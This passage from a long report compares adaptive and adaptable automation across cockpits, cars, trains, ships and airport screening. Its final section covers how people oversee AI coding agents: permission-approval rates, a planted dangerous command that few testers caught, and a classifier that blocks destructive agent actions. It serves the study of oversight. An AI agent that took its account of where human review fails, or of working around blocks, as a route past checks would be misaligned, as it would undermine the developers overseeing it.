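Delegation makes the automation easier to predict, because operators know what they have asked for, but giving the instructions takes some effort. Miller has argued that people inevitably lose some direct control if automation is to save them work. Delegation at least lets them choose which control to give up.

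Letting operators choose the automation also adds work for the buyer, because engineers have to write and test every play and operators have to learn them. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that finely varied levels of automation can leave operators unsure which configuration is in effect. They summarize US Air Force experiments in which people assigned new imaging jobs to several drones and then re-routed the aircraft to carry them out. People worked faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. The researchers set the levels in these experiments, but operators who set the level for each task separately could easily lose track too. A play that changes several settings together might avoid this.

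### Asking for help is work

The main objection to adaptable automation goes back to Rouse, who thought that people who need help are too busy to arrange it. They have to notice that they are overloaded, decide what to hand over, give the command and check that it worked.

How much work it takes to ask for automation depends on the interface. Suppose that asking for altitude hold adds 10 points to the pilot's workload during the request, and that altitude hold then removes 15 points. If asking takes three seconds with a button, two seconds of altitude hold offset the added workload (3 × 10 = 2 × 15). If asking takes 30 seconds in a menu, offsetting it takes 20 seconds of altitude hold. A good button therefore avoids most of the added workload, but an overloaded pilot may still not think of pressing it.

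Pilots can also request automation before they need it. A pilot who knows that the attack run starts in two minutes can engage altitude hold now. Crews using associate systems authorized some changes even earlier, on the ground, when they had time to think. The objection is therefore strongest for overloads that nobody anticipated.

Idleness is harder for adaptable automation to address, and the objection usually leaves it out. A bored supervisor who trusts the machine has little reason to ask for work, so a system that waits for requests may not reduce the out-of-the-loop problem. But scheduled periods of manual work, like the preset ten minutes in the engine-monitoring experiment, could help without any sensors.

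### Direct comparisons

Jürgen Sauer and colleagues trained 36 people for three hours on a highly automated process-control simulation, then tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. People in one group chose their own level of automation. In the second group, the level changed in response to events in the simulated plant, and in the third, it changed in response to the participant's performance. No group performed clearly better than the others.

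That result favours the cheapest option, but with about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The people who chose for themselves also managed the system more actively. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reports that in Sauer's comparisons, people were more self-confident with adaptable automation, and performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. This is probably because people can tell they are doing badly when the automation steps in.

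In another of Sauer's experiments, 60 people chose the level of automation freely, after a prompt, or when the system required them to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose high levels of automation. So people can turn to automation when they are under stress, but steady noise leaves them more time to decide than a sudden pile-up of tasks does.

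Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared adaptable and adaptive automation among people supervising several simulated drones. In the adaptable version, participants changed the level of automation themselves. In the adaptive version, the system changed it based on their performance on four types of task. Adaptable automation increased participants' workload, as Rouse would have expected, but they noticed more changes on the display and were more confident in their decisions. Whether these benefits justify the extra workload depends on how much capacity the operator has left.

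Members of the same Air Force group also questioned their own earlier results in favour of adaptive automation, because people may have done better simply because a change in the automation caught their attention. To test this, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, changed the automation level according to performance in one group and elapsed time in another. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. However, the performance-based group went through significantly more changes, so the groups weren't perfectly matched, and Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with yoked participants. If changing the level on a timer does work as well as monitoring performance, the timer is the better purchase.

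Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on many of these experiments, argued in her 2022 article *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* that operators should control the level of automation. Her view carries weight because her 2011 and 2012 experiments were among the better evidence for adaptive systems.

Johnson's paper is more favourable to adaptive automation. It pools experiments from 2000 to 2025 and finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. An average like this can justify flexible automation, but it doesn't settle whether the machine or the operator should start the changes.

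Some designers want to combine delegation with adaptation by the machine. De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues describe such a system for controlling drones in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*. But if the adaptation depends on the operator's state, the hybrid saves no money, because it needs the sensors as well as the playbook.

### The Army's 24 aviators

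The most recent evidence from professional pilots comes from a November 2025 USAARL report. Twenty-four Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The automation could take over any of these tasks but was deliberately imperfect, scoring about 80% on most of them, similar to a novice or slightly better.

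The researchers triggered the automation with workload scores calculated in advance for each of the 192 possible combinations of subtasks. They didn't use sensors because they considered turning raw body signals into usable instructions "technically infeasible" for now. The software could also look five seconds ahead because it knew the scenario's script, which would not be available in a real cockpit.

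Each pilot flew four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of two design choices:

- With a voluntary handoff, a switch turned red when the system suggested automating a task and green when it suggested taking one back, and the pilot decided. With a forced handoff, the system made the change and the pilot could neither start nor reverse one.
- A transparent display had an extra panel with the current workload estimate and the thresholds, and let the pilot adjust the system's decisions to some extent. An opaque display had only the switches.

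The simulation froze from time to time and asked pilots about the current state of the tasks (perception), what it meant (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). These are some of the average results:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
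| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Pilots' own workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The clearest effect of voluntary handoffs was on comprehension, which rose from about 0.64 to 0.84 on average. One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had recently been automated, and pilots who had pressed the switch themselves would remember that better. The gain may therefore be mostly in awareness of the automation. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs. Scores on the radio task were much better, and handoff method had no significant effect on the combined workload measure (p = 0.205), so having to decide doesn't seem to have burdened the pilots much.

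USAARL also concluded that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration, the match between how much pilots relied on the automation and how well it performed. The main evidence is that pilots looked less at tasks the machine was doing, but the difference was statistically significant only for the fuel task, and their questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly. Looking less is a doubtful sign of good calibration when the automation performs like a novice, and looking too little was the problem in the engine-monitoring experiments.

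The finding about transparency is harder to accept. USAARL concluded that transparent displays raised workload (p = 0.002 on the combined measure) and recommended opaque displays for most operations. But the pilots rated their workload about the same with either display. Of the individual workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays. USAARL reversed these scores before the analysis so that higher numbers meant more workload. In their original direction, as in the table above, both scores were better with the transparent display. Projection was also better with the transparent display, although USAARL wrote that opaque displays improved it. Either the published averages or the interpretation must contain a mistake, so this evidence alone doesn't justify hiding the system's reasons from pilots.

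*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) notes that transparency usually helps people use automation accurately, though it can also bias them towards agreeing with the machine. In the study, letting operators choose how much information they received did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. This is a reason not to assume that operators benefit from controlling everything, or to rely too much on USAARL's suggestion of showing explanations on demand.

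USAARL acknowledges that the sample was small, that few of the pilots were in mid-career, and that trust may take longer to develop than the study allowed. The simulator also lacked the motion and the stakes of a real flight. Most proposals for adaptive automation would let pilots override a change, but the forced condition did not, which may exaggerate the advantage of voluntary handoffs.

The design has a bigger gap for a buyer, because it can't show that the suggestions are worth paying for. In the voluntary condition, the machine still estimated the workload and suggested the changes, so the condition was not purely adaptable. No group decided without suggestions, used fixed automation or worked by hand. The study does support leaving the decision to pilots. In a real aircraft, the suggestions might need the same sensors and calibration as forced changes, although a false suggestion would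 do less harm.

### What the machine has to add

Any adaptive system can still let pilots turn on the automation themselves, so automatic activation adds value only when a pilot fails to do so in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helicopter fleet's pilots have 4,000 spells of overload a year and engage altitude hold in time in 90% of them. That leaves 400 spells without help. A system that engages altitude hold in 80% of those would help in 320 spells a year.

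If the machine gave three false alerts an hour, like the earlier hypothetical detector, it would also make 30,000 needless changes, or about 94 for every useful one. If the sensors, calibration and upkeep cost $2 million a year, each useful change would cost $6,250.

If pilots asked in time in only 20% of the spells, the machine would help in 2,560 others. It would make about 12 needless changes for each useful one, and each useful change would cost about $780. The case for machine initiation therefore depends heavily on how often operators fail to ask, which none of the comparisons above measures. It also depends on what happens when they don't get help, since many overloaded pilots cope anyway and a good share of the "useful" changes would prevent nothing.

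Savings on staff could justify spending much more on adaptive automation. O'Hara and Higgins quote an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. But operator-commanded automation can save staff too, so the adaptive part is worth its cost only if it lets the plant run with even fewer people. The regulator would then have to accept a crew size that was safe only if the workload estimate was right.

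Machine initiation is much easier to justify when the operator has no time to ask for help. If a collision is two seconds away and the pilot needs three seconds to notice it and press a button, the pilot can't turn on the automation in time. Even USAARL, which recommends getting the pilot's consent by default, would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or a loss of control. It wants the system to give a clear reason and let the pilot retake control quickly.

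The other case is an operator who can't ask for automation, such as a pilot who has passed out. The share of requests made in time is then zero, and doing nothing may mean losing the aircraft. In both cases, the system can measure the distance to the ground or check whether the pilot answers a prompt. It doesn't have to distinguish a busy pilot from an overloaded one, and neither check needs an electrode or a separate calibration for each pilot.

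## Which systems that step in for an operator have reached service?

Automation that takes over when the operator can't ask for it, or has no time to, is already in service. US fighters pull up by themselves before they hit the ground, and some small aircraft can land without a pilot. Trains have long been able to stop when the driver stops responding, and many new cars can do the same. These systems are the best evidence against the claim that adaptive automation is rare. Few of them estimate the operator's workload, but automation can also count as adaptive if a change in the situation triggers it.

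### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, looking at something else, or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). The Air Force tried warnings first. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when the pilot had the situation under control, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed the warning because they were too busy or had passed out. Extra training didn't help, and flying experience did not affect the crash rate.

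The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves out the pilot's reaction altogether:

1. Software uses GPS to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, which is a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, divides it into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side-on profile of the ground.
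4. If the predicted path touches the profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery.
5. Control then goes back to the pilot.

None of these steps involves estimating the pilot's attention or workload, so the recovery is the same, and begins at the same moment, whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

The designers required, in order of priority, that the system not cause an accident, not stop pilots from doing their mission, and prevent collisions with the ground, which is its purpose. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive.

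The second requirement was hard to meet because a fighter pilot may fly very low on purpose. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. After that moment, an automatic recovery would no longer seem premature. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment at which a recovery can still succeed. If pilots pulled up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment (an invented figure), the software would have 1.5 seconds in which taking over is both safe and acceptable.

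Pilots can switch the system off, so their trust matters. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. The pilots also liked being able to see a recovery coming from two chevrons on the head-up display, which move toward each other as it approaches. These pilots had watched the system work many times, so an ordinary squadron might be more suspicious. Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively because they count on being rescued.

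The results are good, though published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved are hard to reconcile. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Lockheed Martin's page describes plans for June 2019 as upcoming, so the current total is probably higher. Nobody can be certain that a given pilot would have crashed, but there is little doubt in some cases, including two reported by Popular Science in which the pilot had lost consciousness and came round during the pull-up.

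The system also acts very rarely. More than 600 F-16s carried it by 2016. If each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use in their cost estimates, 12 saves in five years would be about one per 75,000 flight hours. Other recoveries may not have been counted as saves. By comparison, the hypothetical workload detector in the section on sensing gave three false alerts an hour.

Auto GCAS still took about thirty years to reach service. The first version flew on a research F-16 in the mid-1980s, and a later one worked on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive. The Air Force then upgraded its F-16s for other reasons, after which Auto GCAS needed only new software. By then, tests had produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and Air Combat Command reports an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of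 aircraft. Unlike a carmaker, the Air Force pays for the system and would also have to pay for the crashes it prevents, so the savings go to the buyer. The US Navy is now adopting it too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Aircraft that land themselves

Many small business aircraft fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers will probably die. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, was designed for this case. It picks an airport, flies there, talks to controllers with a synthetic voice, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot doesn't touch anything for a set time or the cabin loses pressure.

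Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a situation different from the one its designers had in mind. According to the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), two pilots were climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers when the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks. When the cabin altitude passed the set limit, the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft headed for an airport near Denver.

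Both pilots were conscious and could have flown the aircraft themselves. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why cabin pressure had failed, so they left Autoland on and watched it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can deactivate Autoland at any point. But the pilots could not take back the radio while leaving Autoland in control of, for instance, the descent and navigation. The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)".

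Meanwhile, Autoland's synthetic voice kept falsely announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the emergency and tower frequencies. According to the FAA's statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the pilot had lost communication with controllers. Another pilot heard a couple of calls from someone in an oxygen mask and then nothing. The tower closed the airport to other traffic, and the aircraft landed safely.

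This was a success, but the system was triggered by low cabin pressure, which doesn't prove that the pilots need help. It is a good reason to suspect that they soon will, because pilots without oxygen at that height have only a few minutes before they can no longer think clearly. Cabin pressure is also easy to measure. A mistaken activation does little harm as long as the landing works and a pilot can cancel it, whereas a missed activation could kill everyone aboard.

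More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), and the Colorado flight was still the only recorded emergency activation. One landing is too little evidence to judge the system's reliability, but owners are evidently willing to pay for it. The US and European authorities both cleared it for another aircraft type in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Authorities will therefore certify a machine that automatically takes over an entire flight, if the alternative is bad enough.

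### Cars that check on their drivers

More people encounter operator monitoring in cars than in any other machine, partly because European Union law requires two monitoring systems, both of which only warn the driver. A drowsiness warning has been compulsory in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024. Many cars infer drowsiness from steering, which becomes less regular as the driver tires. A distraction warning became compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. It must sound when the driver looks down, for example at a phone, for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h or for more than 6 seconds at lower speeds.

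United Nations regulations, which Europe and many other countries apply, go further for cars that steer themselves. Regulation 171 covers partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must call for attention, make the call more insistent, and finally slow down if the driver still doesn't respond. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automation, in which the driver may stop watching the road in certain conditions but must take over when asked. The car checks that the driver is still available, for example from eye blinks and head movements. When it reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over and must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, usually in its lane. *Effects of Cognitive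 Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as the first fully certified Level 3 system. Drive Pilot is currently limited to 95 km/h in Germany, and a car at that speed travels about 260 metres in ten seconds.

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings of new cars for European buyers. It has no legal power, but carmakers want its five-star rating. Its 2026 protocol gives more credit to cars that continuously track the driver's eyes and head with cameras, and to cars that act on the result. If the driver is looking at a phone, for example, the car might give its collision warning earlier, and if the driver is unresponsive, it might bring itself to a controlled stop. The earlier warning is adaptive automation in the strict sense, because an estimate of the operator's state changes what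 the machine does. The change is small, but cars with such functions are on public roads. They are the clearest exception to the pattern found earlier, in which none of the aircraft, control-room or medical systems qualified.

More ambitious versions are still only proposals. *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes a car that continuously raises or lowers its level of automation according to the driver's state, the difficulty of the road and the car's abilities. It leaves to future work reliable ways of estimating all three and a model of how they combine into risk.

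It is less clear whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation, each of whom drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added one beep, then two, and finally sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

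The drivers received 3,858 reminders, about nine per driver per day, and only 16 ended in a lockout. Over the month, drivers responded faster and let fewer reminders escalate, but they also looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things and triggered more first reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. The sensor required only a nudge of the wheel, which drivers could give without looking up.

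*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a similar result from a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist. The 29 drivers had higher odds of being distracted or taking both hands off the wheel when they used the system in the last two weeks than when they drove manually, although the pattern differed between groups. Neither study had a group that used the same automation without monitoring, so drivers might have been even less attentive without the reminders.

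The monitoring varies in quality. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated 14 systems and found that none met all its requirements (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. Ford's reacted, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

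There is even less evidence on crashes. IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president compared the technology to power windows and heated seats. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years, but they cover the automation as a whole and can't show whether better monitoring would have changed the result. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, does reduce crashes. Cicchino (2017) found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. Like Auto GCAS, automatic braking responds to an imminent collision regardless of where the driver is looking.

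Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off, which may partly replace monitoring drivers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would take their hands off the wheel. The finding covers only what owners say they would do, and more careful drivers may choose those cars. Still, this fixed division of work gives the driver something to do, and it is simpler than a system that has to detect when the driver has stopped doing anything.

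Drivers also don't reliably turn to automation when they are overloaded, a question the comparisons of adaptive and adaptable systems left open. In Halin and colleagues' simulator study of cruise control, 29 people drove with and without a mental arithmetic task. The task had no significant effect on how much they used cruise control, and they used it less on the more difficult roads. They may have been right not to trust it in heavy traffic, but the results give some support to Rouse's view that people who need help don't arrange it.

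### Simple checks on attention

Railways, shipping and airport security have long used cruder methods that don't estimate how attentive someone is. Systems on trains and ships require a response from the operator at intervals, and those in airport security give screeners test items to find.

A train driver has to hold down a pedal or handle, and in many countries must also release it or press a button regularly. On German trains, if the driver does nothing for 30 seconds, a light comes on, a warning tone sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the emergency brake engages 2.5 seconds after that. This works well when a driver collapses away from the controls, but less well when the driver falls onto them. In 2003 a driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, near Sydney, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. The train took a curve much too fast, and seven people died, including the driver.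 After a collision at Hinton, Alberta, killed 23 people in 1986, the inquiry heard that crews commonly defeated the pedal by wedging it down with something heavy, such as a worn brake shoe.

Requiring a regular press prevents both problems but creates another. A driver who presses at least every 30 seconds does so 120 or more times an hour, and an action repeated that often stops needing thought. Accident investigators have concluded in several cases that exhausted drivers kept resetting the device while barely awake. A press shows only that someone can move a foot, so the railway can't infer from it that the driver has seen the signal.

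Ships have a similar alarm for the officer on watch, who may be alone on the bridge at night with the autopilot steering. International rules require one on passenger ships and larger cargo ships. The officer must reset a timer before it runs out, and it can be set to between 3 and 12 minutes. If it runs out, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or another officer. At the longest setting, a ship moving at 14 knots would cover nearly three nautical miles between the last reset and the cabin alarm.

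This alarm requires a response far less often than the railway device, so it is less of a nuisance but slower to help. Its main weakness is that crews can turn it off. In February 2015 the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed in western Scotland. The officer on watch had been drinking rum and had lost track of where the ship was, and nobody had switched the alarm on. It would have helped by calling another officer. It is hard to establish how many groundings such alarms have prevented, because an officer who wakes up in time has little reason to report it.

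Airport baggage screeners have the opposite problem from an overloaded pilot, because they look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for objects such as tools missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. To counter this, threat image projection occasionally inserts a fake gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button on spotting it, and a message appears saying that the threat was fake. The message also appears if the screener misses it.

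Threat image projection, which inserts images of fake threats into the X-rays that baggage screeners check, is the closest thing in routine use to the ten minutes of manual work that improved monitoring in the Catholic University experiments. It also solves a problem those experiments left open, that real failures are too rare to practise on. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection afterwards. Part of such a gain comes from people becoming more willing to report a threat, so they also stop more harmless bags.

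Screeners can learn to recognize the fake threat images, because a small library soon becomes familiar and a badly inserted gun may not fit inside the bag. The US government switched the system off after the attacks of September 2001, partly because it feared delays and panic if screeners mistook the fakes for real threats, and brought it back in 2003 with a library of about 2,400 images. Managers also get a running score for each screener from the fake threats, which makes the system more valuable to its buyer and gives screeners a reason to get good at spotting fakes in particular.

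### Is it enough to act rarely, briefly and on something visible?

Auto GCAS and automatic emergency braking suggest a hypothesis, that systems reach service when they act rarely, for a short time and on a condition that anyone could check. The other systems are a test of it:

| System | Trigger | Duration | Scope | Override | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted impact with the ground | Seconds | Flight path | Pilot can override it or switch it off | Air force, which also bears the losses |
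| Autoland | Button, loss of cabin pressure or no input from the pilot | Until the aircraft has stopped | The whole flight | Pilot can cancel it | Aircraft owner |
| Attention warnings in cars | Gaze, eyelids or steering | Seconds, often many times a day | A warning, then slowing in some cars | Driver responds | Car buyer |
| Takeover request in Level 3 cars | Limit of the automation, or driver not available | Ten seconds or more, then until the car stops | Steering and speed | Driver takes over | Car buyer |
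| Train vigilance device | No response in time | Until the train stops | Brakes | Driver responds before the brakes come on | Railway |
| Ship's watch alarm | No response in 3 to 12 minutes | Until somebody answers | Alarm only | Officer resets it, captain can switch it off | Shipowner |
| Threat image projection | A schedule that screeners can't see | Seconds, repeatedly in a shift | One image, no task changes hands | None needed | Airport or security agency |

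Autoland doesn't fit this pattern. It acts rarely, and anyone can check the conditions that trigger it, but it takes over everything and keeps control until the engines stop. In Colorado it announced a landing 19 minutes ahead. Attention warnings don't fit either, since Tesla's drivers got about nine a day. The drowsiness warning also fails the third condition, because nobody in the car can check an estimate of tiredness drawn from steering movements, yet the European Union requires this warning in every new car.

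In all of these systems, mistakes do little harm compared with the harm the system prevents. Auto GCAS could do a lot of harm by pulling up at the wrong moment, so its designers made sure that it almost never would. The drowsiness warning is often wrong, but a false alarm only briefly disturbs the driver. Autoland and the train brake are drastic, but lives are usually at risk when they act. Adaptive automation driven by workload has neither the reliability of Auto GCAS nor the mild effects of the drowsiness warning, because its estimates are often wrong and each change moves a real task between the operator and the machine.

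However, a system whose mistakes do little harm may still not succeed. Auto GCAS was mostly ready in 1998, but affordable hardware took another 16 years. Sedasys, the sedation machine, also acted on readings that anyone could check, but it sold too poorly to stay on the market. The hypothesis also comes from looking at systems that succeeded. A fair test would need a list of abandoned systems that acted rarely and briefly on an observable condition, and companies seldom publish such lists.

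A rival explanation is that these systems reached service because someone in authority required them. Rules require driver monitoring in Europe, vigilance devices on many railways and watch alarms on ships, and governments run or regulate airport screening. An air force can order its own fleet to carry Auto GCAS. Only Autoland depended on individual owners choosing to buy it, and it can land the plane after the pilot passes out. Nobody has ever required an adaptive cockpit that shares out the ordinary work of flying, so it has had to be sold on a modest and uncertain improvement in performance.

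## What does the record imply for keeping people engaged with deployed AI?

Some AI products now put their users in much the same position as the helicopter pilot with altitude hold. A coding agent is a program built on a large AI model that writes software and acts on the programmer's computer by editing files, running commands and downloading things from the internet. A developer might ask one to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The agent reads the code, changes two files and runs some tests, stopping before certain steps to ask the developer for permission. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, but after dozens of them, one might be for a command that would delete the customer database.

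There are five main proposals for keeping that developer useful. The software could ask only about risky steps, make approval deliberately slower, or slip in test cases and periods of unaided work. It could also give the agent more or less freedom depending on how attentive the developer is, which is adaptive automation in the strict sense, or let developers decide how much the agent may do alone, which is adaptable automation.

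### How often people approve, interrupt and stop reading

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in a thousand were dangerous.

The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real developers may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But the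 testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Two research teams surveyed users about their own habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers.

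| What people did or reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission request | 97% of requests | Anthropic, product records |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic, product records |
| Started a session with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, product records |
| Refused a planted dangerous command | 13.6% of testers | Anthropic, experiment |
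| Read requests carefully | 47.7% | Salerno and colleagues, self-reported |
| Skim requests | 33.6% | Salerno and colleagues, self-reported |
| Approve by default | 20.6% | Salerno and colleagues, self-reported |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | 69.2% | Salerno and colleagues, self-reported |
| Often approve at least one kind of action without close review | 64% | Wu and colleagues, self-reported |

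Almost half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven testers stopped the dangerous command. The groups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but people probably overestimate how closely they read.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. So warning people about the risks is unlikely to be enough.

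The share of rejected plans is the most encouraging number in the table. Developers can more easily judge whether "rewrite the payment page" is the right fix for a fault than whether a line of commands is safe. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to stay engaged with an agent's direction much longer than with its individual steps.

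### Asking only about risky steps

The most obvious remedy is to ask developers less often, so that they have attention left for the requests that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this risk-adaptive screening. The paper's review found that no product had adopted the method, although it was the only one claimed to be both secure and undemanding.

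Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. In the simulation, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, right 60% of the time at the 45th, and right 20% of the time from the 65th on. When the software passed on all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it passed on 64% of them, 42% got through.

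This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. The assumption was also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, which is worse than Turan's reviewer at its most exhausted. If real developers perform similarly, asking them to review commands less often won't make them reliable.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested selective asking with people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, like buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve or block every action. For the other group, a model allowed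 eight actions and asked the user about the remaining ten, which included all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 60% of those seven, and the second blocked 54%.

Asking people fewer questions did not make them stricter, though 18 questions are hardly enough to tire anyone. The study also measured overreach, but people don't always object to it. Most people in both groups were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight.

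Anthropic went further and mostly stopped asking developers to approve actions. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds another way or asks the developer. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

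The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught 6 of them (about 5%). So if the testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, the total caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used it for different work, and one of Anthropic's own models did the grading.

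Compared with the cockpit systems, screening actions faces few obstacles:

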